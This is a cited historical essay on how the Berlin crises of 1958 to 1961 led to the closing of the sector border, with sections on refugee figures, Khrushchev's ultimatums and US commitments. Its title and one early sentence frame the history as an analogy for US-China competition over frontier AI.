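# The Berlin Wall as a Tacit Settlement of the Berlin Crises, and What a Similar Status Quo Would Mean for Frontier AI

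## Divided Berlin and the meaning of a tacit settlement

The Berlin Wall was the fortified border that East Germany closed around West Berlin on 13 August 1961 and guarded until November 1989. Since 1958 the Soviet Union had twice demanded that the United States, Britain and France withdraw their troops from West Berlin, and the three governments had refused both times. The Wall stopped East Germans from leaving for the West through West Berlin, but it left the Western troops in place. President John F. Kennedy's government condemned the Wall but did not try to knock it down, and in time the danger of war over Berlin receded.

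The two sides in Berlin signed no agreement in August 1961, so whether they settled anything that month has to be judged from other evidence. The United States and China now compete over frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. They too may have to live with an arrangement that neither would sign.

### One city, four powers

On 12 September 1944, before they had defeated Germany, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in London which part of the country each army would occupy. Berlin lay more than 100 miles inside the Soviet zone, but because it was the capital, they agreed that Greater Berlin would belong to no zone and that the occupying powers would run it together. France joined them in July 1945, and Stalin insisted that the French zone and the French sector of Berlin come out of the British and American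 shares.

These details come from the US Department of State's *Berlin 1961* (1961), a pamphlet published in the month the border closed. It is useful for dates and texts, but it is also advocacy, and its legal conclusions are the American side of a dispute. *Berlin 1961* argues that the Western powers gave up territory in exchange for their place in the city. When Germany surrendered, their armies held more territory than the London plan gave them. As they entered Berlin on 1 July 1945, American and British forces handed the Soviet Union land with more than eight million inhabitants. Washington therefore never regarded its garrison as being there by Soviet permission.

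The joint government did not last. Soviet representatives walked out of the Allied Control Council, which was supposed to govern Germany, in March 1948, and out of the Kommandatura, its counterpart for Berlin, in June. By the end of the year the city had two administrations. In June 1948 the Soviet Union also cut every land and water route between Berlin and the western zones, and for eleven months Allied aircraft carried in the food and coal the western sectors needed. Soviet forces could not seriously obstruct the flights without shooting planes down, which they did not risk. A four-power agreement reopened the routes in May 1949.

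That autumn the western zones became the Federal Republic of Germany, and the Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic (GDR, or East Germany). The GDR claimed East Berlin, the Soviet sector, as its capital. The Western powers recognised neither the claim nor the state. By 1961 about 2.25 million people lived in the three western sectors and 1.1 million in the eastern one.

Four-power status, the legal position that the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union jointly held rights in the whole of Berlin, survived all this. It allowed the Western powers to keep troops in their own sectors and send personnel into the Soviet one. It also gave them grounds to object when one power changed the city's arrangements on its own. But it gave them no practical say over how the Soviet Union and its German allies governed East Berlin.

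### Western access and East German access

In a despatch of 7 August 1961, officials at the US mission in Berlin distinguished two problems of access to West Berlin. The "first Berlin access problem" was how the Allies and West Germans got there across GDR territory. The "second Berlin access problem" was whether the 16 million people of East Germany and East Berlin could get in. The despatch is among the declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Wall, Fifty Years Ago* (2011).

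Written agreements supported Western access to Berlin, but less fully than might be expected. On 14 June 1945 President Truman cabled Stalin asking for free access by air, road and rail for United States forces, and Stalin promised "all necessary measures". Later that month the Allies agreed on particular roads, rail lines and air lanes. Truman's wording covered only soldiers. The Department of State held that the right to be in Berlin "plainly" included the same protection for food, coal and civilian trade, which was a reasonable inference. The Western position became more difficult in 1954 and 1955, when the Soviet Union gave the GDR control of its own borders and of German traffic between West Germany and West Berlin. The Soviet Union remained responsible for Allied military traffic. If it had handed that over as well, the Western powers would have had to either deal with a state they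 did not recognise or fight their way past it.

East Germans reached West Berlin by crossing the sector border, the line inside the city between the Soviet sector and the three Western ones. After the GDR sealed its 1,378-kilometre border with West Germany in 1952, Berlin was the last loophole, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone/GDR in the Federal States*. People crossed the sector border on foot, by subway and on the elevated railway. Police watched it, and anyone with heavy luggage risked arrest, so refugees did best to look like commuters.

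This border stayed open for nine more years. An exhibition text on the Wall gives the usual reason, which is that all four Allies had authority in Berlin, so the GDR could not close the line completely (Memorialul Revoluției, 2023). That can only be part of the explanation, because the GDR did close the line in August 1961, when the city's legal status had not changed. Four-power status made a closure more damaging politically, because the Western powers could denounce it as a breach of their own rights as well as a cruelty to East Germans. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, called the closure a "flagrant violation of the right of free circulation throughout the city".

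Closing the border would also divide a working city. Documents at the National Security Archive describe train lines that ran through both halves of Berlin and "border crossers", East Berliners who held day jobs in West Berlin. Soviet leaders understood that the closure would look bad to Germans on both sides.

The two kinds of access were separate in law but not entirely in practice. West Berlin was surrounded by East Germany, so most refugees who crossed the sector border then flew through the air corridors to camps in the Federal Republic. Anyone who gained control of Western access could therefore have severely restricted the exodus too, without building a wall. East Germans seem to have understood this. The CIA's station in West Berlin attributed much of the 1961 exodus to a fear that a Soviet treaty with the GDR would end the "last chance to escape".

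The rival governments did not care equally about Western access to West Berlin and East Germans' freedom to come and go. On 9 August 1961, four days before the border closed, Rusk told American ambassadors in Paris that the vital interests were the Western presence in West Berlin and physical access to it. He did not include East Germans' freedom of movement, which was the urgent matter for the GDR. A measure that ended that freedom but left Western access alone would give the East what it most needed and take from the West something it valued but had not promised to fight for.

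### How many left, and who they were

Estimates of the exodus run from about 2.5 million to nearly 4 million. Most of the spread comes from what each source counts.

*Viele wollten weg*, from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), gives yearly figures based on the monthly reports of the West German ministry for refugees. By these figures, 2,531,540 people left the GDR between 1949 and the end of 1960. Departures peaked at 331,390 in 1953, when Soviet tanks put down a workers' uprising. They fell to 143,917 in 1959, then rose to 199,188 in 1960 and surged again in the summer of 1961. Including 1961, the total is 2,738,566, consistent with the 2.7 million in German History in Documents and Images' *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)*.

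*Unsettled Germans* (Limbach, 2011), a dissertation on how West Germany received the refugees, gives a higher total for the influx, more than three million. The highest figure, 3,854,552, comes from a 1991 study by Hartmut Wendt and appears in Zeitzeugen Brandenburg's *Fluchtbewegung aus der DDR und dem Ostsektor von Berlin 1950 bis 1988* (2025).

| Source | Period | Whom the figure covers | Total |
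|---|---|---|---|
| bpb | 1949 to 1960 | Registered arrivals, all routes | 2,531,540 |
| bpb | 1949 to 1961 | Registered arrivals, all routes | 2,738,566 |
| German History in Documents and Images | 1949 to August 1961 | People who went to the West, all routes | about 2.7 million |
| Department of State | 1949 to August 1961 | Refugees since Western records began | over 2.6 million |
| Department of State | 1945 to August 1961 | An estimate that includes the years before records | 3.3 million |
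| Limbach | 1949 to 1961 | Refugees into West Berlin and West Germany | over 3 million |
| Zeitzeugen Brandenburg | 1950 to 1961 | A wider count of movement to the West | 3,854,552 |

The largest and smallest of these figures are compatible. In Wendt's table, 67.7 percent of his 3.85 million registered in the emergency reception procedure, the West German process for admitting arrivals from the East. That makes about 2.61 million people, almost exactly the sum of the ministry's yearly figures for the same years. The remaining third presumably moved without going through the procedure. The narrower count also includes only people who applied within half a year of arriving, according to a note in German History in Documents and Images' *Die Altersstruktur der Flüchtlinge aus der DDR in die Bundesrepublik Deutschland*.

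East German records also support the order of magnitude. *Republikflucht* (van Melis and Bispinck, 2006), a study of the exodus based on East German files, found the GDR's own statistics in chronic disorder. Even so, the East German and Western figures, compiled by hostile bureaucracies, do not differ greatly, and they rise and fall together.

None of these totals is a count of people who escaped through Berlin, although writers often use them that way. The Department of State wrote that a large majority came through the city, but the reception records don't clearly confirm this. Commissions in West Berlin examined 78 percent of applicants in 1953, 33 percent in 1957 and 43 percent in 1960, and camps in West Germany examined the rest. Some of the people examined in West Germany will have crossed in Berlin and flown out before anyone processed them, so the records cannot show how many came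 through the city. It is safe to say that about 2.5 million people had left by all routes by the end of 1960, and that Berlin was the main opening the GDR had not yet closed.

The totals are also gross figures. An East German document of August 1960, which van Melis and Bispinck reprint, says that 63,076 people moved to the GDR in 1959. The figure served as propaganda, and later research found that about two-thirds of such migrants were former refugees going home. Even so, the GDR's net loss was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

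The loss was still severe because of who left. According to the bpb series, roughly half the refugees were under 25 in every year from 1953 to 1961. In 1960 about a quarter were between 18 and 24, and only 7 percent were 65 or older. Around a fifth had worked in industry and manufacturing, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)*. Doctors, teachers and engineers left as well. The GDR gave doctors privileges to keep them, and many stayed longer than others did but eventually left.

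West German authorities recognised just under a quarter of the arrivals as political refugees. Van Melis and Bispinck doubt that the rest can be sorted by motive, because private, economic and political reasons were usually mixed. A young teacher who could not change jobs without official permission, for example, had both a career grievance and a political one. The causes of the departures lay in the system the GDR's leaders were building, so they could not remove those causes without giving up the system.

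### What would make it a settlement

A tacit settlement is an arrangement that rivals keep to in practice without signing or publicly approving it. Several other things superficially resemble one.

Governments that sign a treaty can quote its text to one another, as the parties to the London agreement of 1944 did for decades. The parties to a tacit settlement have to infer its terms from each other's conduct, especially from what the other side could do but doesn't. They can go on denouncing the arrangement in public indefinitely. Diplomats call one half of such a settlement acquiescence, which means deciding not to resist a rival's act while still calling it illegitimate. Acquiescence by one side is not yet a settlement, because the rival might take the concession and keep pressing for more.

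This also distinguishes a settlement from a surrender. If the Western garrisons had left West Berlin under threat, they would have surrendered what they had pledged to defend. Accepting a closed sector border was arguably a smaller surrender, because the Western powers gave up the right they claimed to circulate freely throughout the city. Whether it was one depends on what came afterwards. If it led to giving way on Western access, the West was surrendering in stages, but if the Soviet Union stopped there, both sides had kept what they could not do without.

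A lull is harder to distinguish from a tacit settlement, because the two may look the same while the lull lasts. Rivals leave a quarrel alone for many reasons other than an understanding, such as when another crisis takes up their attention or one of them is waiting until it is stronger. A quiet year in Berlin would therefore be weak evidence of a settlement.

A settlement can be both stable and unjust, so using the word here does not imply approval. The parties to this one were governments. East Germans who wanted to leave had no part in the arrangement and suffered most of the harm it caused.

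The test for the Berlin case, and later for AI, is whether each side knew what the other would tolerate, acted on that knowledge, and kept to the arrangement when someone challenged it.

Each part needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence of knowledge must date from before the event and show what reached the other side. A secret American cable can show what Washington would tolerate, but not that anyone in Moscow knew it. Public speeches and diplomatic conversations are better evidence of what Moscow knew, as are Soviet and East German records where they exist. A government doesn't have to be certain to know enough, as long as it thinks a move will probably go unanswered and has grounds for thinking so.

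It is harder to show that a government acted on this knowledge, since it might have done the same thing without it. The best sign is restraint in the details. The planners closed the sector border from the eastern side but left the Western garrisons and their supply routes alone, as one would expect if they had a fair idea of where the Western limit lay.

The last part requires an actual challenge, in which one side tests the line and the other must decide whether to hold it, move it or fight over it. In Berlin that could mean a dispute over an official's papers at a checkpoint or harassment of planes in the air corridors. The key question is whether the side that could have pushed further chose to stop.

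## Khrushchev's two ultimatums, November 1958 to June 1961

In the autumn of 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set out to end the Western presence in Berlin without attacking it. He announced his plan at a friendship rally in Moscow on 10 November (*Speech by Soviet Premier Nikita S. Khrushchev at a Soviet-Polish Meeting*, 1958). He said the Western powers were using their privileges in West Berlin to undermine the GDR, so the Soviet Union would hand its remaining functions in the city to the East Germans. On 27 November, the Soviet government sent the Western governments a formal note with a six-month deadline.

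### The note of 27 November 1958

Much of the Soviet Foreign Ministry's *The Berlin Ultimatum* (1958), as the note is now known, recounts the wartime alliance from Moscow's side, and its legal argument draws on that history. Moscow argued that the Western powers had broken the joint policy for Germany agreed at Potsdam in 1945 by rearming West Germany and taking it into NATO. It also held that governments that break an agreement lose their rights under it. The Soviet Union therefore regarded the London protocol of September 1944, which covered the occupation zones and Greater Berlin, as "null and void".

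A weakness of this argument is that the London protocol is almost a year older than the Potsdam Agreement, so the Western right to be in Berlin did not originate at Potsdam. The ministry tried to address this by claiming that the Potsdam conference had approved the earlier agreements. Within days, Selwyn Lloyd, the British Foreign Secretary, replied in the UK Parliament that no government could repudiate the Berlin agreements on its own.

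The Soviet government demanded that West Berlin become a free city, an "independent political unit" belonging to neither German state, with no armed forces on its territory. The American, British and French garrisons would have to leave. The city could keep its own government and its capitalist economy. The four powers and both German states would promise to respect its status, and the United Nations might help to observe it. In return, West Berlin would have to prevent "hostile subversive activity" against the GDR, and it would need an arrangement with the GDR to guarantee traffic in and out. Moscow offered to place industrial orders there and to sell it food. The free city would not include East Berlin. The Soviet government said it would be most natural for the whole city to join the GDR, and described the free city as a sacrifice by the GDR.

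The Soviet Union would leave the procedure for Allied military traffic unchanged for six months. If the powers had not reached an "adequate agreement" by then, it would carry out its plan through an agreement with the GDR, which would take full control of its own land, water and air space. Soviet officers would stop dealing with their Western counterparts on all Berlin matters. If Washington rejected the free city proposal, the former occupying powers would have nothing left to discuss.

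Historians usually describe the penalty as a separate peace treaty, as Selvage does in *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*. This would be a Soviet treaty with the GDR alone, giving it control of the routes to West Berlin. But the ultimatum's clause on what would happen after six months mentions only "an agreement with the GDR", and a treaty became the usual threat later. A treaty would go further in law, because Moscow could claim that it ended the occupation altogether. Either way, East German officers would take charge of Allied convoys on the road to Berlin.

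### Why the threat was hard to answer

Khrushchev explained the plan to Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, on the day of his speech. The Polish record, *Minutes from the Discussion between the Delegation of the PRL* (1958), is blunter than the note. When Gomułka asked whether he meant to approach the three Western powers, Khrushchev said no. He would stop performing the Soviet functions, and the Western governments would then have to turn to the GDR about transit. Otto Grotewohl, the East German premier, was "firm", Khrushchev added, "and that's when the tension begins".

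Suppose an American convoy reached a checkpoint after the handover and an East German officer asked for its papers. If the American commander showed them, his government would have begun to deal with a state it did not recognise, and conceded that this state could decide who got through. If he refused, the barrier would stay down. He could turn back, and the garrison would eventually lose its road access. Or he could drive through, and the United States would have used force first, against East Germans rather than Soviet troops.

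American politicians understood this. In a memorandum in the State Department's published records on the Soviet Union, Senator Hubert Humphrey warned in June 1961 that if Americans had to shoot Germans, Khrushchev would be "peacefully out of it". President Kennedy replied that the United States should keep holding the Russians responsible.

Western diplomats proposed a middle course, which was to treat the East German officers as agents of the Soviet Union so that an Allied driver could show them papers without recognising their government. Khrushchev told East German leaders in June 1959 that Moscow had immediately rejected this. He could hardly have accepted it, since it would have removed the pressure on the West to recognise the GDR that the handover was supposed to create.

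The plan also depended on the West not fighting, and Khrushchev was sure it would not. He told the Poles that five years earlier the Soviet Union had no hydrogen bomb and could not reach the United States, but that it now had both the bomb and the missiles. He expected some kind of economic blockade in reply, and said the Soviet Union would feed West Berlin itself. He was overconfident about at least one Western leader, predicting that Charles de Gaulle, who feared the Germans, would not actively support them. France then took the hardest line of the three Western powers.

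### Competing explanations of his motives

On 14 November, before the formal note arrived, the American ambassador in Moscow cabled the State Department about the speech. In the telegram, reprinted by Alpha History, he said that he and his British and French colleagues thought the most likely cause was East Germany's weakening internal situation, together with West Germany's growing military strength.

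Later evidence supports them on East Germany. In *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, Zubok (1993) used newly opened Soviet party and foreign ministry archives. He found that Soviet economic planners knew East German living standards would fall drastically without Soviet subsidies, and that officials feared West Germany could take over the GDR by economic pressure alone. Khrushchev asked Gomułka whether he was supposed to give up 18 million people "for nothing, without a fight". Selvage concludes that Khrushchev's central goal was Western recognition of the GDR. Recognition would make the East German government look permanent, including to citizens considering leaving. The free-city terms did not mention refugees, but control of the routes would also have let the GDR restrict the exodus.

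Good evidence supports the nuclear explanation too. According to Zubok, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and his foreign minister told the Soviet ambassador in Bonn in the spring of 1957 that they were about to adopt a nuclear armament programme. Khrushchev sent a harsh note and cut off a confidential channel to Adenauer. Soviet anxiety eased in the summer of 1958, after de Gaulle cancelled a joint French and West German nuclear project. But in October the ambassador told Walter Ulbricht, the East German party leader, that atomic armament was now legal in West Germany and that together they might delay the build-up by two or three years.

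But if Khrushchev's main worry had been West German nuclear weapons, he had a more direct remedy. Poland had just renewed its proposal for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Europe that would cover both German states. A crisis over Berlin was bound to damage that proposal, and the draft of Khrushchev's speech reportedly shocked Gomułka. Selvage describes the choice as a victory for the East Germans in an argument within the Soviet bloc over whether recognition or regional disarmament should come first. In the published minutes, Khrushchev complains about West Germany's NATO membership but doesn't mention West German nuclear weapons.

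The argument that Khrushchev acted for prestige rests on his rivalries with other Soviet leaders. In June 1957 senior colleagues had tried to remove him, complaining, among other things, that his concessions to the West had achieved nothing. Oleg Troyanovsky, who became his aide in 1958, told Zubok that this was on Khrushchev's mind as he planned the showdown. Khrushchev had also attacked two earlier rivals, Beria and Malenkov, for being ready to abandon East Germany, which tied his own reputation to the GDR's survival. But Zubok thinks Khrushchev's leadership was unchallenged by the autumn of 1958. When a West German colleague suggested at the time that Khrushchev wanted to strengthen himself before a party congress, the three ambassadors likewise replied that he had no need to.

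Ulbricht and China probably affected the timing more than the aim. In August 1958, without telling Moscow, the Chinese government began preparing to retake islands off its coast from the Nationalists on Taiwan. Soviet diplomats talked it out of a landing. Zubok argues that Khrushchev, having restrained an ally in Asia, needed to look resolute in Europe. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, then compared the US commitment to Taiwan with the one to West Berlin. Ulbricht seized on the comparison, told the Soviet ambassador that Germany would be next, and urged Khrushchev to act "from a position of strength".

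Khrushchev had no careful plan. Zubok judges the ultimatum to have been "ninety percent improvisation". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, drafted the peace treaties only on Christmas Eve, a month after the note. On 10 November Khrushchev had no intention of negotiating with the West, but by 27 November he was inviting it to talks. The weakness of the GDR is still the best-supported motive, because it comes up in his private conversations in 1958 and 1959 and in the ambassadors' telegram. He might have been able to solve that problem without getting the Western garrisons out, although he doesn't seem to have seen it that way yet.

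### Geneva, Camp David and Paris

The Western governments disagreed about how to reply. De Gaulle wanted to call Khrushchev's bluff, while the British, under Harold Macmillan, wanted to negotiate. President Eisenhower started close to the French position and came to think he could negotiate without looking weak. In February 1959 the three powers refused Khrushchev the summit he wanted and offered a conference of foreign ministers, with observers from both German states. He accepted in March.

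By then he had softened the threat in private. Soon after the note, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington passed Vice-President Nixon a message that there would be no war over Berlin. In January, Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union didn't want to make the West lose face. When the six months ran out on 27 May 1959, the ministers were in their third week of talks at Geneva, and nothing happened.

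The records of Khrushchev's meetings with the East German leadership that June show why. Hope Harrison, who translated them for the same bulletin as Selvage's article, found that Khrushchev regarded the ultimatum as a success. It had brought the West into negotiations, and he called the presence of East German officials there "de facto recognition". He told Ulbricht that he did not know whether he would ever sign the treaty, but that the prospect of it was a "Damocles' sword" to hold over the West. Signing would have ended the threat and started the confrontation at the checkpoints. Ulbricht did not press him, saying that a treaty would aggravate the situation and that the GDR was not economically ready for it.

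Both men also thought that delay would help them. Khrushchev predicted that the GDR would begin to overtake West Germany's standard of living in 1961, and concluded, "Therefore, our position is to gain time." The prediction was badly wrong. The number of people leaving the GDR rose again in 1960, and Khrushchev returned to the question with a weaker ally.

At Geneva the two sides discussed an interim agreement. By Khrushchev's account, the Americans offered to reduce their force in West Berlin from 10,000 to 7,500 and to stop espionage and propaganda from the city if Moscow guaranteed their rights there. The Soviet negotiators wanted the interim period to end with the troops leaving, and the West refused. Khrushchev had told Ulbricht "Let's not set a time limit", but that same month he and Gromyko proposed new limits of 12 and 18 months. The Western ministers took these as further ultimatums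 and called a recess.

Eisenhower had said that he would meet Khrushchev only if the Geneva talks made real progress. An invitation went out on 11 July anyway because of a misunderstanding among American officials. Khrushchev now had the invitation he wanted, and the ministers went home in August without an agreement.

Eisenhower and Khrushchev met at Camp David in September 1959. Eisenhower told Khrushchev that ultimatums were unwise, but he also admitted that the situation in Berlin was "abnormal". Khrushchev put off the deadline and hinted that he might drop it. They agreed to settle questions such as Berlin by negotiation, and planned to continue at a four-power summit in Paris. Khrushchev left thinking a deal was possible, though Eisenhower had given him no reason to expect that Western troops would leave. According to Zubok, Khrushchev preferred a compromise with Washington and Bonn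 to a treaty with the GDR alone, and wanted West Berlin to be neutral ground, while Ulbricht wanted to annex it. Khrushchev would not accept the city as it stood, because it put a piece of prosperous West Germany in the middle of the weak GDR.

The goodwill had begun to fade by February 1960, when Eisenhower told reporters that he favoured a more liberal law on sharing nuclear secrets with allies. Soviet embassies and intelligence stations sent Moscow many cables about his remark. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Khrushchev went to the Paris summit, demanded an apology from Eisenhower, and walked out when he did not get one. The summit ended before the leaders could deal with Berlin. Eisenhower had only months left in office, so Khrushchev waited for the next president.

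### Vienna, June 1961

Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961. They discussed Germany on the second day, and Kennedy thought it was the subject Khrushchev had come to talk about. Khrushchev proposed a peace treaty with both German states and a free city in West Berlin. He was willing to consider an interim arrangement, but if the United States refused that as well, he would sign a treaty with the GDR alone in December. He said that no force in the world would stop him, and that once the treaty existed, the Soviet Union would never accept American rights in Berlin.

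Kennedy answered that Western troops were in Berlin by contractual right and did not need East German permission. He said that if he withdrew them, nobody would trust American commitments again. He defended the existing balance of power in Germany and objected that Khrushchev was proposing to overturn a four-power agreement by himself. After lunch he spoke privately with Khrushchev again, to make sure he understood that access to West Berlin was a vital American interest. Khrushchev replied that if there was to be a war, it might as well come now.

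On 6 June Kennedy described the meeting to the leaders of Congress. According to the State Department's memorandum of that session, he called the time limit the only new point in the demand, but Humphrey pointed out that Khrushchev had set time limits before. Kennedy expected Khrushchev to sign the treaty, and said that the United States would then "say simply we do not accept it". Like Macmillan, he thought it possible that nothing else would happen. So the signing would not itself be a cause of war. The important question was whether anyone then interfered with Western traffic. For that to happen, Khrushchev would have to start the blockade, and Kennedy thought this gave the Soviet side a problem of its own.

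Accounts of the meeting varied with the audience. Charles Bohlen, a senior American diplomat, told State Department planners that nothing had really been gained or lost on Berlin and that the Soviet position was "essentially a very weak one". Kennedy told Congress that Khrushchev had been very tough but not disagreeable, but he told the journalist James Reston that Khrushchev had savaged him.

Writers still dispute whether Kennedy also signalled in Vienna that he would accept the division of the city. Those who think he did point out that Kennedy spoke of defending the Western presence in West Berlin and the routes to it, although four-power status covered the whole city. When Humphrey asked on 6 June whether East Berlin had been mentioned, Kennedy said no. Khrushchev could reasonably have concluded that the American commitment stopped at the sector border.

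The counterargument is that Kennedy was responding to the demand Khrushchev had made. Khrushchev had threatened Western rights and access, and there is no sign that he raised closing the border. A State Department telegram of 8 June, sent to guide American posts in discussing the summit, said that Kennedy had made clear his determination to uphold "all Western rights, including that of access, in Berlin". Taken literally, "all Western rights" includes the right to circulate in the Soviet sector.

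Kennedy did not approve a closed border, and nobody appears to have asked him to. But he told Khrushchev in person, twice in one day, what the United States regarded as vital, and he did not include freedom of movement for East Germans. Whatever Kennedy intended, that was useful information for anyone planning to close the border, though it was not yet a promise not to intervene.

### What the West prepared to fight over

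After the first ultimatum, the United States, Britain and France set up a secret staff, code-named Live Oak, to prepare land and air operations that would keep the routes to West Berlin open. The planners assumed that the GDR or the Soviet Union would obstruct Allied traffic, and that the three powers would then have to decide how forcefully to respond.

The Western forces in West Berlin could not have won a battle for the city. Khrushchev joked to Macmillan that the West could send 100,000 troops there and only make its position worse, because they would be trapped in a war. The garrison mattered because nobody could take the city without attacking American, British and French soldiers. It was also small enough to supply by air, and Kennedy told congressional leaders that four flights a day would be enough for the American troops. Feeding more than two million West Berliners would have required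 a much larger airlift, and Senator Richard Russell said he was against another airlift for the time being. When Kennedy asked him what to do if the East Germans denied access after a treaty, Russell called it a big decision and hoped that firmness would prevent it. Kennedy's government did not settle its answer until July, when it defined the three essentials it would fight for.

The congressional leaders asked on 6 June about deadlines, airlifts, the free city and the recognition of East Germany. The memorandum records no question about what the United States would do if the GDR closed the sector border. Live Oak's task was to protect Allied routes, not those East Germans used, so a closure on the eastern side would leave it no blocked road to reopen. Two diplomats at the Soviet embassy in East Berlin had already reported to Moscow in February 1958 that the open sector border made West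 Berlin more dangerous to the GDR, though they advised controls there only as a last resort.

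## How each side arrived at a closed border, June to 12 August 1961

In July 1961 more than 1,100 refugees a day from the GDR reached West Berlin and West Germany. At that rate about 400,000 people would have left in a year, well above the 1953 record. Officials at the US mission in West Berlin called the rate "unquestionably disastrous" for the East German economy, according to records at the National Security Archive. On 9 August more than 1,600 people registered at Marienfelde, West Berlin's refugee reception centre.

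Uhl and Wagner (2003), in *Ulbricht, Chruschtschow und die Mauer*, used East German and Soviet files to reconstruct how the two governments responded. The GDR's planners had expected to lose 80,000 people in all of 1961, but almost 160,000 had left by mid-August. According to Uhl and Wagner, nearly 95 percent of those who left in 1960 went through Berlin, up from 40 percent in 1956. If these shares are right, the reception records greatly understate how many people crossed in Berlin.

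Each attempt to slow the exodus seemed to speed it up. According to Time's *Torschlusspanik*, named after the German word for the fear that a gate is closing, 1,532 people registered at Marienfelde on the day that Willi Stoph, a deputy premier, announced secret new measures. Police were taking almost all males between 12 and 35 off trains bound for East Berlin. The GDR had good reason to give no notice if it was going to close the border.

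The historian Paul Maddrell accepts that stopping refugees was the main purpose of closing the border, but argues that the East German government also wanted security, as it claimed. The open border was the chief cause of an intense security crisis in the GDR during the 1950s, and Western secret services had long feared that the communists would close it for that reason.

### Ulbricht's long campaign

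Ulbricht first asked Moscow for a closed border in 1952. Soviet officials turned him down, calling the idea "politically unacceptable and grossly simplistic", according to the Wilson Center's 2001 release *New Evidence on the Building of the Berlin Wall*. In March 1953 they told him that closing the border would do too much damage to Soviet relations with the Germans and the Western powers, and that he should give his citizens fewer reasons to leave.

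His government prepared anyway. In May 1952 it cut the telephone lines between the two halves of Berlin and closed 200 of the 277 land and water routes into the city. In the mid-1950s the East Berlin police drew up "Plan Anton", whose last stage was to end all free movement across the sector border. During a currency exchange in October 1957 the GDR briefly closed that border, which showed that it could do so quickly. Even so, the CIA thought in February 1959 that West Berlin was "impossible to seal" because it had too many streets, woods, lakes and canals around it.

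Without asking Moscow, Ulbricht began making the border harder to cross in the autumn of 1960. On 24 October Khrushchev wrote to him that nothing should change there before they met in November. In January 1961 the East German Politburo, the party's ruling committee, set up a working group to stop the exodus, whose members included Erich Honecker, who ran the border closure that August. In March Ulbricht argued his case at a meeting of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, describing Berlin as a great hole in the middle of his republic. The allies rejected a fortified line through the city. Khrushchev feared it would look like an admission that socialism was bankrupt.

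Uhl and Wagner suspect that Khrushchev nevertheless began to change his mind in March, perhaps in private talks with Ulbricht. East German preparations became more concrete soon afterwards. On 3 May the GDR's National Defence Council ordered the creation of a 1,500-strong police command for the sector border and a motorised riot-police brigade of more than 3,500 men for Berlin. The brigade drew so many men from other districts that riot-police units elsewhere shrank by a third, which suggests that the leadership expected to use it soon.

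On 19 May the Soviet ambassador in East Berlin, Mikhail Pervukhin, warned Moscow that the East Germans wanted to stop free movement into West Berlin as soon as possible, and complained of their "impatience and a somewhat unilateral approach". Ulbricht could have sent his own police to the sector border, but he needed Soviet troops behind them in case East Germans rebelled or Western forces intervened. Moscow therefore risked having to back him up if he acted without its agreement.

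### Khrushchev agrees

Khrushchev went to the Vienna summit hoping for a treaty and came back with only a new deadline. On 15 June, eleven days after the summit, a West German reporter asked Ulbricht whether making West Berlin a free city would mean a state border at the Brandenburg Gate. He replied that nobody intended to build a wall, though she had not mentioned one. If the remark was deliberate, he may have wanted to calm people who were thinking of leaving, or to frighten more of them into going and so force Moscow to act. Uhl and Wagner point out that his answer was not simply a lie, because Ulbricht would have preferred to control the routes out of West Berlin.

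In late June or early July, Ulbricht invited Pervukhin and a young Soviet diplomat, Yuli Kvitsinsky, to his country house. He told them that the GDR would inevitably collapse if the border stayed open, and that he could not guarantee that he would keep control. On 4 July Pervukhin advised Gromyko that closing the border would be technically difficult and politically unwise, but perhaps unavoidable.

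Khrushchev had meanwhile asked the Soviet commander in the GDR, Ivan Yakubovsky, whether Berlin could be closed off. Yakubovsky sent maps to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, and persuaded him that it could. This account comes from Khrushchev's son Sergei. Alexander Fursenko, a Russian historian who had access to the presidential archive, found that the Soviet party leadership approved an operational plan at the very start of July. Kvitsinsky thought he remembered the final approval reaching the embassy on 6 July.

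The accounts don't fully agree, and two of them rest on memory, but they suggest that Khrushchev first consented in the first week of July. Harrison gives late July in a 2011 essay for the Wilson Center, but she may mean the joint military planning, which began on 25 July, rather than his first consent. The older theory that the Warsaw Pact made the decision in August leaves too little time for the preparations, and a reviewer in the journal sehepunkte (2004) doubted it for the same reason.

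Khrushchev did not agree to everything Ulbricht wanted. Early in July Ulbricht sent Moscow proposals for rail and air traffic. Moscow accepted the rail proposals but rejected the air proposals without discussion. The air proposals would have moved West Berlin's civil flights to Schönefeld, an airport in the GDR, and allowed East German officials to check aircraft at the airports inside West Berlin. East German officers had also considered blocking those airports with barrage balloons and radio jamming. Uhl and Wagner conclude that Khrushchev thought the air proposals could lead to war, because they infringed Allied rights, and that he saw dividing the city as less dangerous.

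On 25 July the Soviet and East German chiefs of staff met and agreed that police and border guards under the East German interior ministry would hold the sector border, while soldiers of both countries stayed behind them. Two days later, Soviet officers and interior ministry officials finished a map of the barriers.

### What Washington said, and what it kept to itself

By late July Kennedy's government had reduced its commitment in Berlin to three essentials: the presence of Western troops in West Berlin, free access to it, and its security and viability. As in Vienna, the commitment covered only West Berlin.

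American diplomats had already considered what they would do if the GDR closed the border. John Ausland, who worked on Berlin at the State Department, wrote on 18 July that the United States should "help advertise it to the world" and might consider economic countermeasures, but he did not want to make the situation worse. On 22 July the department sent the embassy in Bonn a cable, drafted by Ausland, that described the Soviet leaders as sitting on "top of a volcano". The department expected them to tolerate the exodus for a while but to support restrictions if it continued. It also told the embassy that Washington did not want a revolt in East Germany "at this time".

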